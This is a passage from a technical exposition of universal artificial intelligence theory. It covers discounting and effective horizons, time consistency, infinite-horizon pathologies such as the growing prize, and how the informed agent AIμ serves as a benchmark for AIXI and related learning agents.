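The usual choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$ with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the weighted prize is $0.9^k \times k/(k+1)$:

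| Cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Weighted prize | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.547 | 0.525 |

The agent takes the prize in cycle 3. In general, in cycle $k$ it waits another cycle as long as $(k+1)^2 < 1/(1-\gamma)$, so with $\gamma = 0.999$ it waits until cycle 31.

One justification for geometric weights is a constant risk of death. An agent that survives each cycle with probability 0.9 and values nothing after its death has the same preferences as an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$. The risk could instead be part of $\mu$. If the prize had a 10 per cent chance of vanishing for good after each cycle, an agent that did not discount would also take it in cycle 3. Lattimore and Hutter mention a proposal, based on this reasoning, to drop discounting and leave all such preferences to the environment. They find it elegant, but note that explicit weights let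 a designer adjust how short-sighted the agent is.

### The effective horizon

A discounting agent has no last cycle, but distant rewards hardly affect what it does. Hutter's 2006 paper measures this with the effective horizon, the number of cycles after which at most half of the remaining weight is left:

$$h^{\text{eff}}_k = \min\{h \geq 0 : \Gamma_{k+h} \leq \tfrac12 \Gamma_k\} .$$

For geometric weights, $\Gamma_{k+h}/\Gamma_k = \gamma^h$, so the effective horizon is $\ln 2 / \ln(1/\gamma)$, rounded up, whatever the agent's age. For $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 7 cycles. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter version that leaves out only a small share $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this horizon is 44 cycles.

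With the weights $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, the agent becomes more far-sighted as it gets older. Each weight equals $1/k - 1/(k+1)$, so everything in the sum $\Gamma_k$ cancels except $1/k$. The remaining weight halves when $1/(k+h) = 1/(2k)$, that is, when $h = k$, so the effective horizon equals the agent's age. Hutter found this appealing because people of age $k$ seldom plan for more than about the next $k$ years.

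In the growing-prize environment, however, this agent is the least patient of the discounting agents. The weighted prize is $1/(k+1)^2$, which is 1/4 in cycle 1, 1/9 in cycle 2 and keeps shrinking, so the agent takes the prize immediately. It would do the same in any later cycle. In cycle 100, waiting one more cycle would reduce the weight by about 2 per cent and enlarge the prize by only about 0.01 per cent. A long effective horizon makes the agent willing to wait for larger gains. In cycle 100 it would wait ten cycles for a reward 21 per cent larger, whereas the geometric agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ would need one 2.9 times as large.

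Hutter objected to geometric weights because they bring back an arbitrary time scale, $1/(1-\gamma)$. Any fixed effective horizon is too short for some task. For example, five cycles are enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. By 2003 Hutter favoured the weights $2^{-K(k)}$, where $K(k)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the number $k$. These weights give an effective horizon that grows faster than any computable function.

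The growth of the horizon also affects whether discounted values converge. If the rewards alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, their average tends to 1/2. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the discounted value has no limit, because it alternates between 0.53 before each 1 and 0.47 before each 0. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$ it converges to 1/2. Hutter proved in 2006 that, for any weights that never increase and have a finite sum, the average and the discounted value have the same limit if both limits exist. If the effective horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, the discounted value converges whenever the average does.

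### Keeping to a plan

The agent with a sliding horizon changes its plan, even though it learns nothing new, because its weights change. In cycle 1 it gives the reward in cycle 3 a weight of 0, and in cycle 2 it gives the same reward a weight of 1. The geometric agent never changes its weights. As Leike puts it, the reward in cycle $k$ has the weight $\gamma_k$ whatever the current cycle is.

Lattimore and Hutter found the exact condition. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that the agent in cycle $k$ gives to the reward in cycle $t$. The agent is time consistent, meaning that it never revises a plan merely because time has passed, if and only if for every $k$ there is a constant $\alpha_k$ with

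$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \geq k .$$

The weights may change with age only by a common factor, which multiplies the values of all policies equally and so preserves their order. If the ratio between the weights of two future cycles changes as the agent ages, we can choose a reward for each cycle such that the agent prefers the first reward at one age and the second at another. In an environment that offers a choice between these two rewards, the agent changes its mind.

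Fixed lifetimes, geometric weights and $1/(k(k+1))$ all meet the condition, since each attaches a weight to the cycle itself. Weights that depend only on the distance $t-k$ fail it unless they are geometric. For such weights, $d^2_{t+1} = d^1_t$, and consistency requires $d^2_{t+1} = \alpha_2 d^1_{t+1}$, so each weight must be the same multiple of the one before. Strotz proved this result in 1955.

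People often fail the condition too. Many prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but after 30 days would rather take the 100 dollars immediately than wait another day for the 110. Hyperbolic weights, such as $1/(1+t-k)$ with time measured in days, reproduce this reversal. At first the larger prize is worth $110/32 = 3.44$ and the smaller $100/31 = 3.23$. Thirty days later the larger is worth $110/2 = 55$ and the smaller 100.

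In April 2000 Hutter suggested that an agent that looks $\beta k$ cycles ahead, for some constant $\beta$, would behave much like one whose weights fall as a power of $k$. But the two can differ completely when the prize grows. An agent with $\beta = 2$ waits forever, because there is always a later cycle within its horizon. An agent with weights of $1/k^2$ takes the prize at once, and only this agent is time consistent. In a footnote to his 2002 paper, Hutter warns that a horizon that changes with age can lead to very poor performance.

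Lattimore and Hutter also considered an agent that knows its weights will change, and used game theory to prove that it has a rational policy. In the growing prize example with $h = 2$, this agent predicts what it will do next. If it would take the prize in the next cycle, it should wait now. If it would wait again, it should take the prize now, because anything later is beyond its horizon. Taking and waiting therefore alternate, so the agent takes the prize in cycle 1 or cycle 2, which is better than waiting for ever.

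### Removing the horizon altogether

With an infinite lifetime and no discounting, no policy is best for the growing prize. Taking it in cycle $k$ is worse than taking it in cycle $k+1$, and never taking it earns 0. Policies can earn totals arbitrarily close to 1, but none earns 1. Comparing average reward per cycle doesn't identify a best policy either, because a single reward below 1 averaged over infinitely many cycles is 0, the same as for never taking the prize.

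Hutter nevertheless found a way to define an action for an infinite horizon in every environment. Let $a^{(m)}_k$ be AIμ's action in cycle $k$ when $m$ is the last cycle that counts, and collect the actions for all lifetimes of at least $m$:

$$A^{(m)}_k = \{a^{(m)}_k,\, a^{(m+1)}_k,\, a^{(m+2)}_k, \dots\} .$$

As $m$ grows, this set can lose members but never gain any, and it is never empty. Since there are finitely many actions, at least one remains in the set for every $m$. The infinite-horizon agent takes any such action, so its choice is optimal for arbitrarily long lifetimes.

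In the growing-prize environment, AIμ waits in cycle $k$ whenever the lifetime $m$ is larger than $k$. For those lifetimes the set contains only "wait", so the construction selects "wait" in every cycle and the agent earns 0, the worst possible result. The best value for a lifetime of $m$ is $m/(m+1)$, which approaches the best conceivable result of 1 as $m$ grows, even though the optimal policies approach the one that always waits.

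Hutter had noticed the problem in April 2000, in an example with higher stakes. After $r$ consecutive idle cycles without reward, the agent can collect a reward of 1 in each of the next $r^2$ cycles. With a lifetime of 110 cycles, the best policy is to idle for 10 cycles and then earn 100. Splitting the time into 18 rounds of two idle cycles and four rewarded ones takes 108 cycles and earns only 72. With a lifetime of 10,100 cycles, AIμ idles for 100 cycles and earns 10,000. As the lifetime grows, the idle share shrinks but the number of idle cycles grows without bound, so in the limit the agent idles forever and earns nothing.

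The April 2000 paper gives the total reward as $\sqrt{T + 1/4} - 1/2$, where $T$ is the lifetime. For $T = 110$ this is 10, which is the number of idle cycles, $r$, and not the reward, $r^2$. The 2003 report corrects the total to $m + 1/2 - \sqrt{m + 1/4}$, where $m$ is the lifetime, which gives 100. It also corrects how the example is classified. Hutter calls an environment farsighted if AIμ's action settles down as the lifetime grows. The earlier paper offered this example as an environment that is not farsighted, but the action does settle down, on idling. The 2003 report therefore presents it as a farsighted environment in which the limit still makes no sense, so checking that the limit exists isn't enough. The report's heading for the example, "Immortal agents are lazy", doesn't quite fit, because in its version the unrewarded cycles are days of work and the rewarded ones are holidays,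 so the immortal agent works for ever.

### Independent episodes

None of this happens when life consists of separate episodes of limited length. Hutter calls an environment factorizable if $\mu$ is a product of one factor per episode, so that nothing the agent does in one episode affects the odds in another. The expected reward from later episodes then adds the same constant to the value of every action. Extending the horizon past the end of the current episode therefore does not change which action is best, even in the limit $m \to \infty$.

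In a constructed variant, the prize lapses after ten cycles and a new one starts to grow from 1/2. If an agent's lifetime is a whole number of these episodes, it waits until the tenth cycle of each and earns 10/11 per episode. Even the agent that looks only two cycles ahead now does this, because it gains nothing by waiting past the tenth cycle.

The fixed boundaries matter because, if a new prize started to grow as soon as the agent took the old one, the episodes would no longer be independent and waiting would delay every later prize. An agent that waits $j$ cycles for each prize earns an average of $1/(j+1)$ per cycle, which is highest for $j = 1$. AIμ would then take a prize of 1/2 in every cycle, whatever its lifetime. The original growing prize causes trouble because the agent can put it off for ever without giving up any other reward.

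Hutter conjectured that the infinite limit gives correct behaviour in a much wider class of environments whose parts are only loosely connected, but he did not define the class exactly. In 2003 he was still unsure whether the horizon was a central problem for any planning system or a minor matter as long as it was very large and simple to describe.

### When a best policy exists

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gave a general condition for an optimal policy to exist. They replaced the sum of rewards with a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to each complete history, and required it to be continuous. For infinite histories this means that for every history $\omega$,

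$$u(\omega) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \inf_{\omega'} u(\omega') = \lim_{n\to\infty} \sup_{\omega'} u(\omega') ,$$

where $\omega'$ ranges over all histories that share their first $n$ cycles with $\omega$. The infimum and supremum are the lowest and highest utilities that these histories can have or approach. Put simply, what happens in the distant future can change the utility by only a tiny amount.

Without discounting, the growing prize violates this condition at one history, the one in which the agent waits forever and gets utility 0. However long the agent has waited, it can still take the prize and earn almost 1, so the supremum never falls towards 0. Wyeth and Hutter warn of this problem with an almost identical example. Discounting restores the condition when rewards are bounded, because rewards after cycle $n$ can contribute at most $\Gamma_{n+1}$ times the largest possible reward, and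 this bound tends to zero as $n$ grows. A best policy then exists for much the same reason that a continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the prize were worth 1/2 in every cycle, waiting forever would still have a much lower utility than waiting a long time and then taking the prize, yet taking the prize at once would be optimal.

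### Computing the best action

An optimal policy may exist even if no program can find it. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that ties between actions can cause this problem even when $\mu$ is computable. In general, a program can only calculate an action's value to more and more decimal places. Enough decimal places will show which of two actions is better, but if their values are exactly equal, the program can run forever without establishing that they are.

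Such a tie occurs in the growing-prize environment with $\gamma = 0.99$, where taking the prize in cycle 9 has exactly the same value as taking it in cycle 10. A line of algebra proves this equality, but no general method can settle every such case from approximations alone.

Leike and Hutter therefore distinguish two tasks:

- **Exactly optimal actions** are limit computable. A program can keep printing guesses that eventually become and stay correct, but it may never be able to tell that it has reached that point.
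- **Nearly optimal actions**, which keep the agent's value within any chosen $\varepsilon > 0$ of the best, are computable. The program calculates each value accurately enough and picks the highest, so a tie no longer matters.

Both results hold for finite lifetimes and for infinite ones with discounting. In the infinite case, the program can use the effective horizon to stop looking ahead once the remaining weight is too small to matter. For any single finite lifetime, the exact policy is a finite table, so some program contains it, but the first result concerns one program that has to work for every lifetime. If a program can calculate all the probabilities and rewards exactly as fractions, ties cause no trouble for a finite lifetime.

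The results also require the weights to be computable. Geometric weights with a computable $\gamma$ are computable, as are the weights $1/(k(k+1))$. Hutter's preferred weights, $2^{-K(k)}$, are not, because no program can calculate $K(k)$ for every $k$.

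## Heaven or hell on the first move: AIμ as the reference for AIXI

AIXI follows the same rule as AIμ, with a weighted average of all computable environments in place of $\mu$. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, wrote the definition in one line:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_k + \dots + r_m) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

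Everything before the last sum is the expectimax expression for AIμ. In the last sum, $q$ is a program, $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, and $U$ is a universal computer that runs it. The sum covers every program that outputs the percepts $e_{1:m}$ when given the actions $a_{1:m}$. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 20-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one. Programs whose outputs don't match the history drop out of the sum, and AIXI needs no other learning procedure.

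The same idea works for any finite or countable class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate environments. Each candidate $\nu$ gets a positive weight $w_\nu$, the weights add up to 1, and the mixture is

$$\xi(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) .$$

The mixture agent, $\pi^\xi$, is the one that maximises value in $\xi$. AIXI is $\pi^\xi$ when $\mathcal{M}$ contains every computable environment (and some that programs can only approximate) and $w_\nu$ is about $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\nu$.

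### Two environments and one irreversible choice

In April 2000 Hutter used an example with two environments, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, and two actions, 0 and 1, to show how far a learner can fall short of AIμ. In $\mu_0$, choosing 0 in the first cycle leads to heaven, where every reward is 1, and choosing 1 leads to hell, where every reward is 0. In $\mu_1$ the outcomes are swapped. The agent's actions after the first cycle don't affect its rewards.

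| First action | Total reward in $\mu_0$ | Total reward in $\mu_1$ | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $m$ | 0 | $m/2$ |
| 1 | 0 | $m$ | $m/2$ |
| AIμ's choice | $m$ | $m$ | $m$ |

AIμ appears in one row, but it is a different policy in each environment. A deterministic policy that doesn't know the environment must pick one of the first two rows, and it earns nothing in one of the two environments. Randomising doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that chooses 1 with probability $p$ expects $pm$ in $\mu_1$ and $(1-p)m$ in $\mu_0$, and the smaller of these is at most $m/2$.

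With equal weights, the best value in the mixture is therefore $m/2$, while the average of the two informed optima is $m$. In 2002 Hutter proved the general relation:

$$V^*_\xi \leq \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu V^*_\nu .$$

The left side uses the same policy in all environments, while the right side uses the best policy for each one. AIμ's value is thus an upper bound in each environment separately, and there may be no single policy that reaches all these bounds.

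The size of the gap depends on what counts as part of the environment. In the two-door problem, $\mu$ averaged over both positions of the prize, so AIμ's value with one cycle was 0.5. If "prize on the left" and "prize on the right" were two separate environments, AIμ would open the correct door and earn 1. In the heaven-and-hell example, if a fair coin toss inside $\mu$ decided which action led to heaven, AIμ could expect only $m/2$.

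Learning can require many mistakes even when none of them is fatal. In another example from April 2000, one of $N$ actions always gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. AIμ takes the right action from the start. A learner has to try them one after another, and for every deterministic learner there is an environment in which it fails $N-1$ times. If the actions are 100-bit strings, that is about $10^{30}$ failures. Each failure rules out only one action, whereas in sequence prediction the learner sees the true bit after every guess.

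### A bound on the shortfall

The mixture agent's shortfall is the difference between AIμ's value and its own value in the true environment. Hutter showed that any rival policy $\pi$ gives a limit on it, as long as the true environment $\mu$ belongs to the class:

$$V^*_\mu - V^{\pi^\xi}_\mu \;\leq\; \frac{1}{w_\mu} \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu \big( V^*_\nu - V^{\pi}_\nu \big) .$$

In words, the mixture agent's shortfall is at most the rival's average shortfall divided by the weight of the true environment. The proof takes two steps:

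$$w_\mu \big( V^*_\mu - V^{\pi^\xi}_\mu \big) \leq \sum_\nu w_\nu \big( V^*_\nu - V^{\pi^\xi}_\nu \big) \leq \sum_\nu w_\nu \big( V^*_\nu - V^{\pi}_\nu \big) .$$

The first inequality holds because no policy beats the informed optimum, so the additional terms cannot be negative. The second holds because a policy's value in $\xi$ is the weighted average of its values in the candidate environments, and $\pi^\xi$ maximises this average. Dividing by $w_\mu$ gives the bound.

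In the problem with one right action, with $N = 10$ and equal weights, a rival that tries the actions in order loses between 0 and 9 rewards, or 4.5 on average. The bound is $4.5 / 0.1 = 45$, although the mixture agent loses at most 9. Over a lifetime of 10,000 cycles, even 45 lost rewards are less than half a per cent of the total. In the heaven-and-hell problem, a rival that always starts with 1 loses $m/2$ on average, so the bound is $m$. This allows the mixture agent to lose everything, which it does in one of the two environments.

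The bound leads directly to Hutter's main theorem of 2002. If there is a sequence of policies, one for each lifetime $m$, whose average reward per cycle approaches AIμ's in every environment of the class as $m$ grows, then the mixture agents' average reward approaches AIμ's too. Hutter calls policies with this property self-optimising. The theorem follows from dividing both sides of the bound by $m$. These policies' shortfalls per cycle relative to AIμ tend to zero in each environment, and because rewards are bounded, the weighted average of the shortfalls does too.

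Under AIXI's weights, the factor $1/w_\mu$ is about $10^{30}$ if the shortest program for the true environment has 100 bits. The theorem therefore describes behavior in the limit and guarantees little about any realistic lifetime.

### Where the mixture agent catches up

The class of ergodic MDPs meets the theorem's condition. In these environments, some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1, so an agent can recover from any mistake. Hutter's proof uses a simple agent that acts at random for about $m^{2/3}$ cycles, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the best policy for its estimates. With a lifetime of a million cycles, it explores for about 10,000 cycles, or 1 per cent of its lifetime. Its estimates then have an error of roughly $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, also 1 per cent. The losses from exploration and estimation error both shrink in proportion to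 $m^{-1/3}$, and if the class is finite, the mixture agent does at least as well as this simple agent, up to a constant factor.

Hutter also lists bandit problems (repeated choices between slot machines with unknown odds), classification, repeated games, factorizable environments and some POMDPs as classes that have self-optimising policies. But the class of all computable environments contains both $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, so no policy, including AIXI's, is self-optimising there.

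As Hutter points out, the theorem concerns a series of agents, each planning for its own lifetime, and doesn't show that any one agent improves with age. A second theorem shows such improvement for discounted rewards. It replaces each weight with its updated value after the history so far, so the proof has to show that the weight of the true environment does not shrink to zero. That weight is $w_\mu$ divided by the ratio of $\xi$'s probability for the history to $\mu$'s. Because this ratio is nonnegative and its expected value never increases from one cycle to the next, it converges to a finite value with probability 1.

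For ergodic MDPs, this version also requires $\gamma_{k+1}/\gamma_k$ to approach 1, so that the effective horizon grows without limit and the share of the remaining reward lost to a period of exploration approaches zero. The weights $1/k^2$ meet this condition, but geometric weights do not.

### Counting from birth or from the present

All these results compare the two agents from the first cycle, or after a history they share. A comparison from the first cycle can be harsh, since one uninformed choice in the heaven-and-hell example loses $m$ rewards. Hutter therefore proposed a milder comparison in April 2000. In his words, "One shouldn't blame somebody too much who makes a single wrong decision". His method follows the history that AIXI actually produces and counts one wrong decision in each cycle where AIμ would act differently after the same history. The fatal first move then counts as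 one wrong decision instead of $m$ lost rewards, because AIμ could do no better once it was in hell.

By this standard AIXI would be asymptotically optimal if the expected share of wrong decisions tended to zero. Hutter suggested weighting each decision by the reward it loses, so that choices between almost equally good actions hardly count. He claimed that AIXI would be asymptotically optimal in every environment "of relevance", and left open whether there were strange exceptions.

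Later work compares values instead of counting decisions. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class if, in every environment $\mu$ of the class, the gap $V^*_\mu(h_{<k}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<k})$ along the agent's own history tends to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time tends to zero.

These standards can be far too easy to meet. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives the example of an agent that kills itself in the first step and counts as asymptotically optimal because it receives 0 from then on, whatever it does. In the heaven-and-hell problem, every policy passes for the same reason, whereas every deterministic policy fails the comparison from birth in one of the two environments. Neither comparison distinguishes a good first move from a bad one, because the agent has no information to base that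 move on.

### Why good predictions don't guarantee good actions

Hutter showed that the expected sum of squared differences between $\xi$'s and $\mu$'s probabilities for the next percept, over the agent's whole life, is at most about $0.35\,K(\mu)$. Since this sum is finite, the mixture's predictions converge to the truth. This convergence does not guarantee that AIXI will end up acting like AIμ.

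But the result covers only the actions that the agent actually takes. Suppose a safe lever always gives a reward of 1/2, while a risky lever always gives 1 in the first of two environments and leads permanently to hell in the second. The mixture gives these environments weights of 0.1 and 0.9. With $t$ cycles left, it values the safe lever at $t/2$ and the risky one at $t/10$, so the mixture agent never pulls the risky lever. If the first environment is the true one, the agent predicts every reward correctly from the first cycle, because both environments agree about the safe lever. But over $m$ cycles it earns only $m/2$, while AIμ earns $m$ by pulling the risky lever every time. Even given the agent's own history, AIμ would choose differently in every cycle, so all of the agent's decisions are wrong.

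Hutter had seen this difficulty in 2000. He called an environment uniform if the prediction error for alternative actions is at most a constant times the error for the action taken, and showed that a bounded-horizon AIXI learns to act well in such environments. But he added that some relevant environments are not uniform.

The mixture agent is cautious because, with these weights, caution has the higher expected reward. An agent that is certain to become asymptotically optimal in the first environment must eventually pull the risky lever. The two environments look identical until it does, so it would also pull the lever in the second one and go to hell. It would still count as asymptotically optimal there because, as *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) notes, the optimal policy does just as poorly after the agent has fallen into a trap.

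### Negative results for AIXI

Hutter conjectured in his 2004 book that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that it is not. Lattimore and Hutter then asked in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) whether any agent could be, even if all environments were deterministic. They found that no computable agent can be weakly or strongly asymptotically optimal. Uncomputable agents can be weakly optimal under some forms of discounting, including geometric, but not under others. They found no agent that is strongly optimal under any reasonable discounting.

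The difference comes from exploration. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop exploring and may then miss a better option that opens up later, whereas a weakly optimal agent can explore forever, as long as it does so less and less often.

The result on strong optimality applies to deterministic policies, which include AIXI. An agent that explores at random can be strongly optimal. The 2019 paper with the suicide example presents such an agent, Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded, but like AIXI it is not computable.

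Leike and Hutter traced AIXI's failures to its prior in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). The definition of AIXI allows any universal computer $U$, and the choice of $U$ affects how long each program is and therefore how much it weighs. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes several unfortunate choices:

- **The dogmatic prior** makes AIXI follow any given computable policy for as long as its expected future reward doesn't fall too close to zero. It works like the risky lever, by giving a large weight to environments that send the agent to hell if it departs from the policy. AIXI never departs from it and so never discovers that there is no hell.
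- **The indifference prior** works for a finite horizon. The computer first reads a string of bits and uses it to scramble the agent's actions. Averaged over all possible strings, every action has the same prospects, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. If the horizon grows while $U$ stays the same, the result no longer holds.

AIμ is a useful fixed point of comparison because it has no prior over environments that could be chosen badly. We can measure how much reward AIXI loses with a dogmatic prior without first agreeing on the right weights.

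### The informed agent as a baseline

AIμ can also serve as a practical baseline in small simulated worlds, as it does in the grid worlds of Aslanides's *AIXIjs*. The gap between AIμ's reward curve and those of AIXI-like agents shows how much reward they lose by not knowing the environment. AIμ and the other agents choose their actions with a sampling-based search that approximates expectimax, so AIμ's curve is only an estimate of the optimum, and a learner could sometimes beat it.

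Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, also use the informed optimum as the standard for their agent, AIQI, which has no model of its environment. AIQI learns to predict its own future reward after each possible action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small probability $\tau$ it acts at random. Kim and Lee proved that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, AIQI can be configured so that, with probability 1, its value on its own history is within $\varepsilon$ of the informed optimum from some cycle onwards, where values range from 0 to 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem requires $\tau$ to be at most 0.001, an average of one random action in a thousand.

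The proof assumes that one of the candidate predictors is correct about AIQI's future rewards, which depend on its own future actions. This condition is demanding, but Kim and Lee point to a known construction that satisfies it.

In the lever example, AIQI would eventually pull the risky lever by chance. In the first environment, it would then learn to earn nearly 1 per cycle, while the mixture agent stays at 1/2. In the second, it would be in hell. The theorem covers both outcomes. Unlike AIQI, the mixture agent can be self-optimising even if another policy produced the history. AIQI learns how much reward followed each action under that other policy, so it will undervalue a good action if the other policy wasted the opportunities that action created.

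### Is the benchmark too strict?

AIμ has information that a learner cannot have, so a learner that makes no avoidable mistakes can still miss all the reward that AIμ gets. Comparing a learner with AIμ therefore seems unfair.

Hutter answered in 2009 that theorems relating AIXI to AIμ can be read as showing how much harder it is to act when $\mu$ is unknown, rather than as a judgment of AIXI. If no policy can solve a task, AIXI's failure at it is not evidence of a flaw in AIXI. The 2002 theorem already excludes such tasks, since it guarantees success only where some policy succeeds.

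AIXI can also be judged by a less demanding standard. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with the universal weights. In the heaven-and-hell problem with equal weights, this standard requires an average reward of only $m/2$, which the mixture agent achieves. But the mixture agent meets this standard by definition, whatever its weights, so even a dogmatic AIXI meets it. A demanding benchmark that doesn't depend on the weights is more informative, provided that we don't blame the agent for the whole gap between its reward and the benchmark.

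### Is the agent part of its world?

The second objection applies to both AIμ and AIXI. Both models leave the agent's own workings out of the environment, but real agents are physical objects that other agents can study, predict and copy. AIXI has an additional problem. It is not computable, so it doesn't belong to the class of environments it considers and, as Genewein and colleagues point out, can't represent itself or another AIXI as part of the world. In 2009 Hutter thought that a satisfactory solution to the multi-agent version of this problem would deserve a Nobel prize or a Turing award.

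*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) replaces environments with "universes" that contain the agent. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and it can treat what it does as evidence about others like it. This matters when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. AIμ treats the copy's move as a part of $\mu$ that its own action doesn't affect, so both AIμ and its copy defect. The embedded agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it can cooperate.

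Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether that is the right way to reason, so the example doesn't prove that AIμ makes a mistake. It does show that "the best that an informed agent could do" has a clear meaning only if the agent affects the world through its actions alone. This assumption is reasonable for a grid world or a game against an ordinary chess program, but not for a world that contains copies of the agent.

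The embedded theory keeps a distinction like the one between AIμ and the mixture agent. Meulemans and colleagues define one equilibrium by the true similarities between agents and another by each agent's beliefs about those similarities. They prove that their agents come close to the belief-based equilibrium if the true universe is among those the agents consider.
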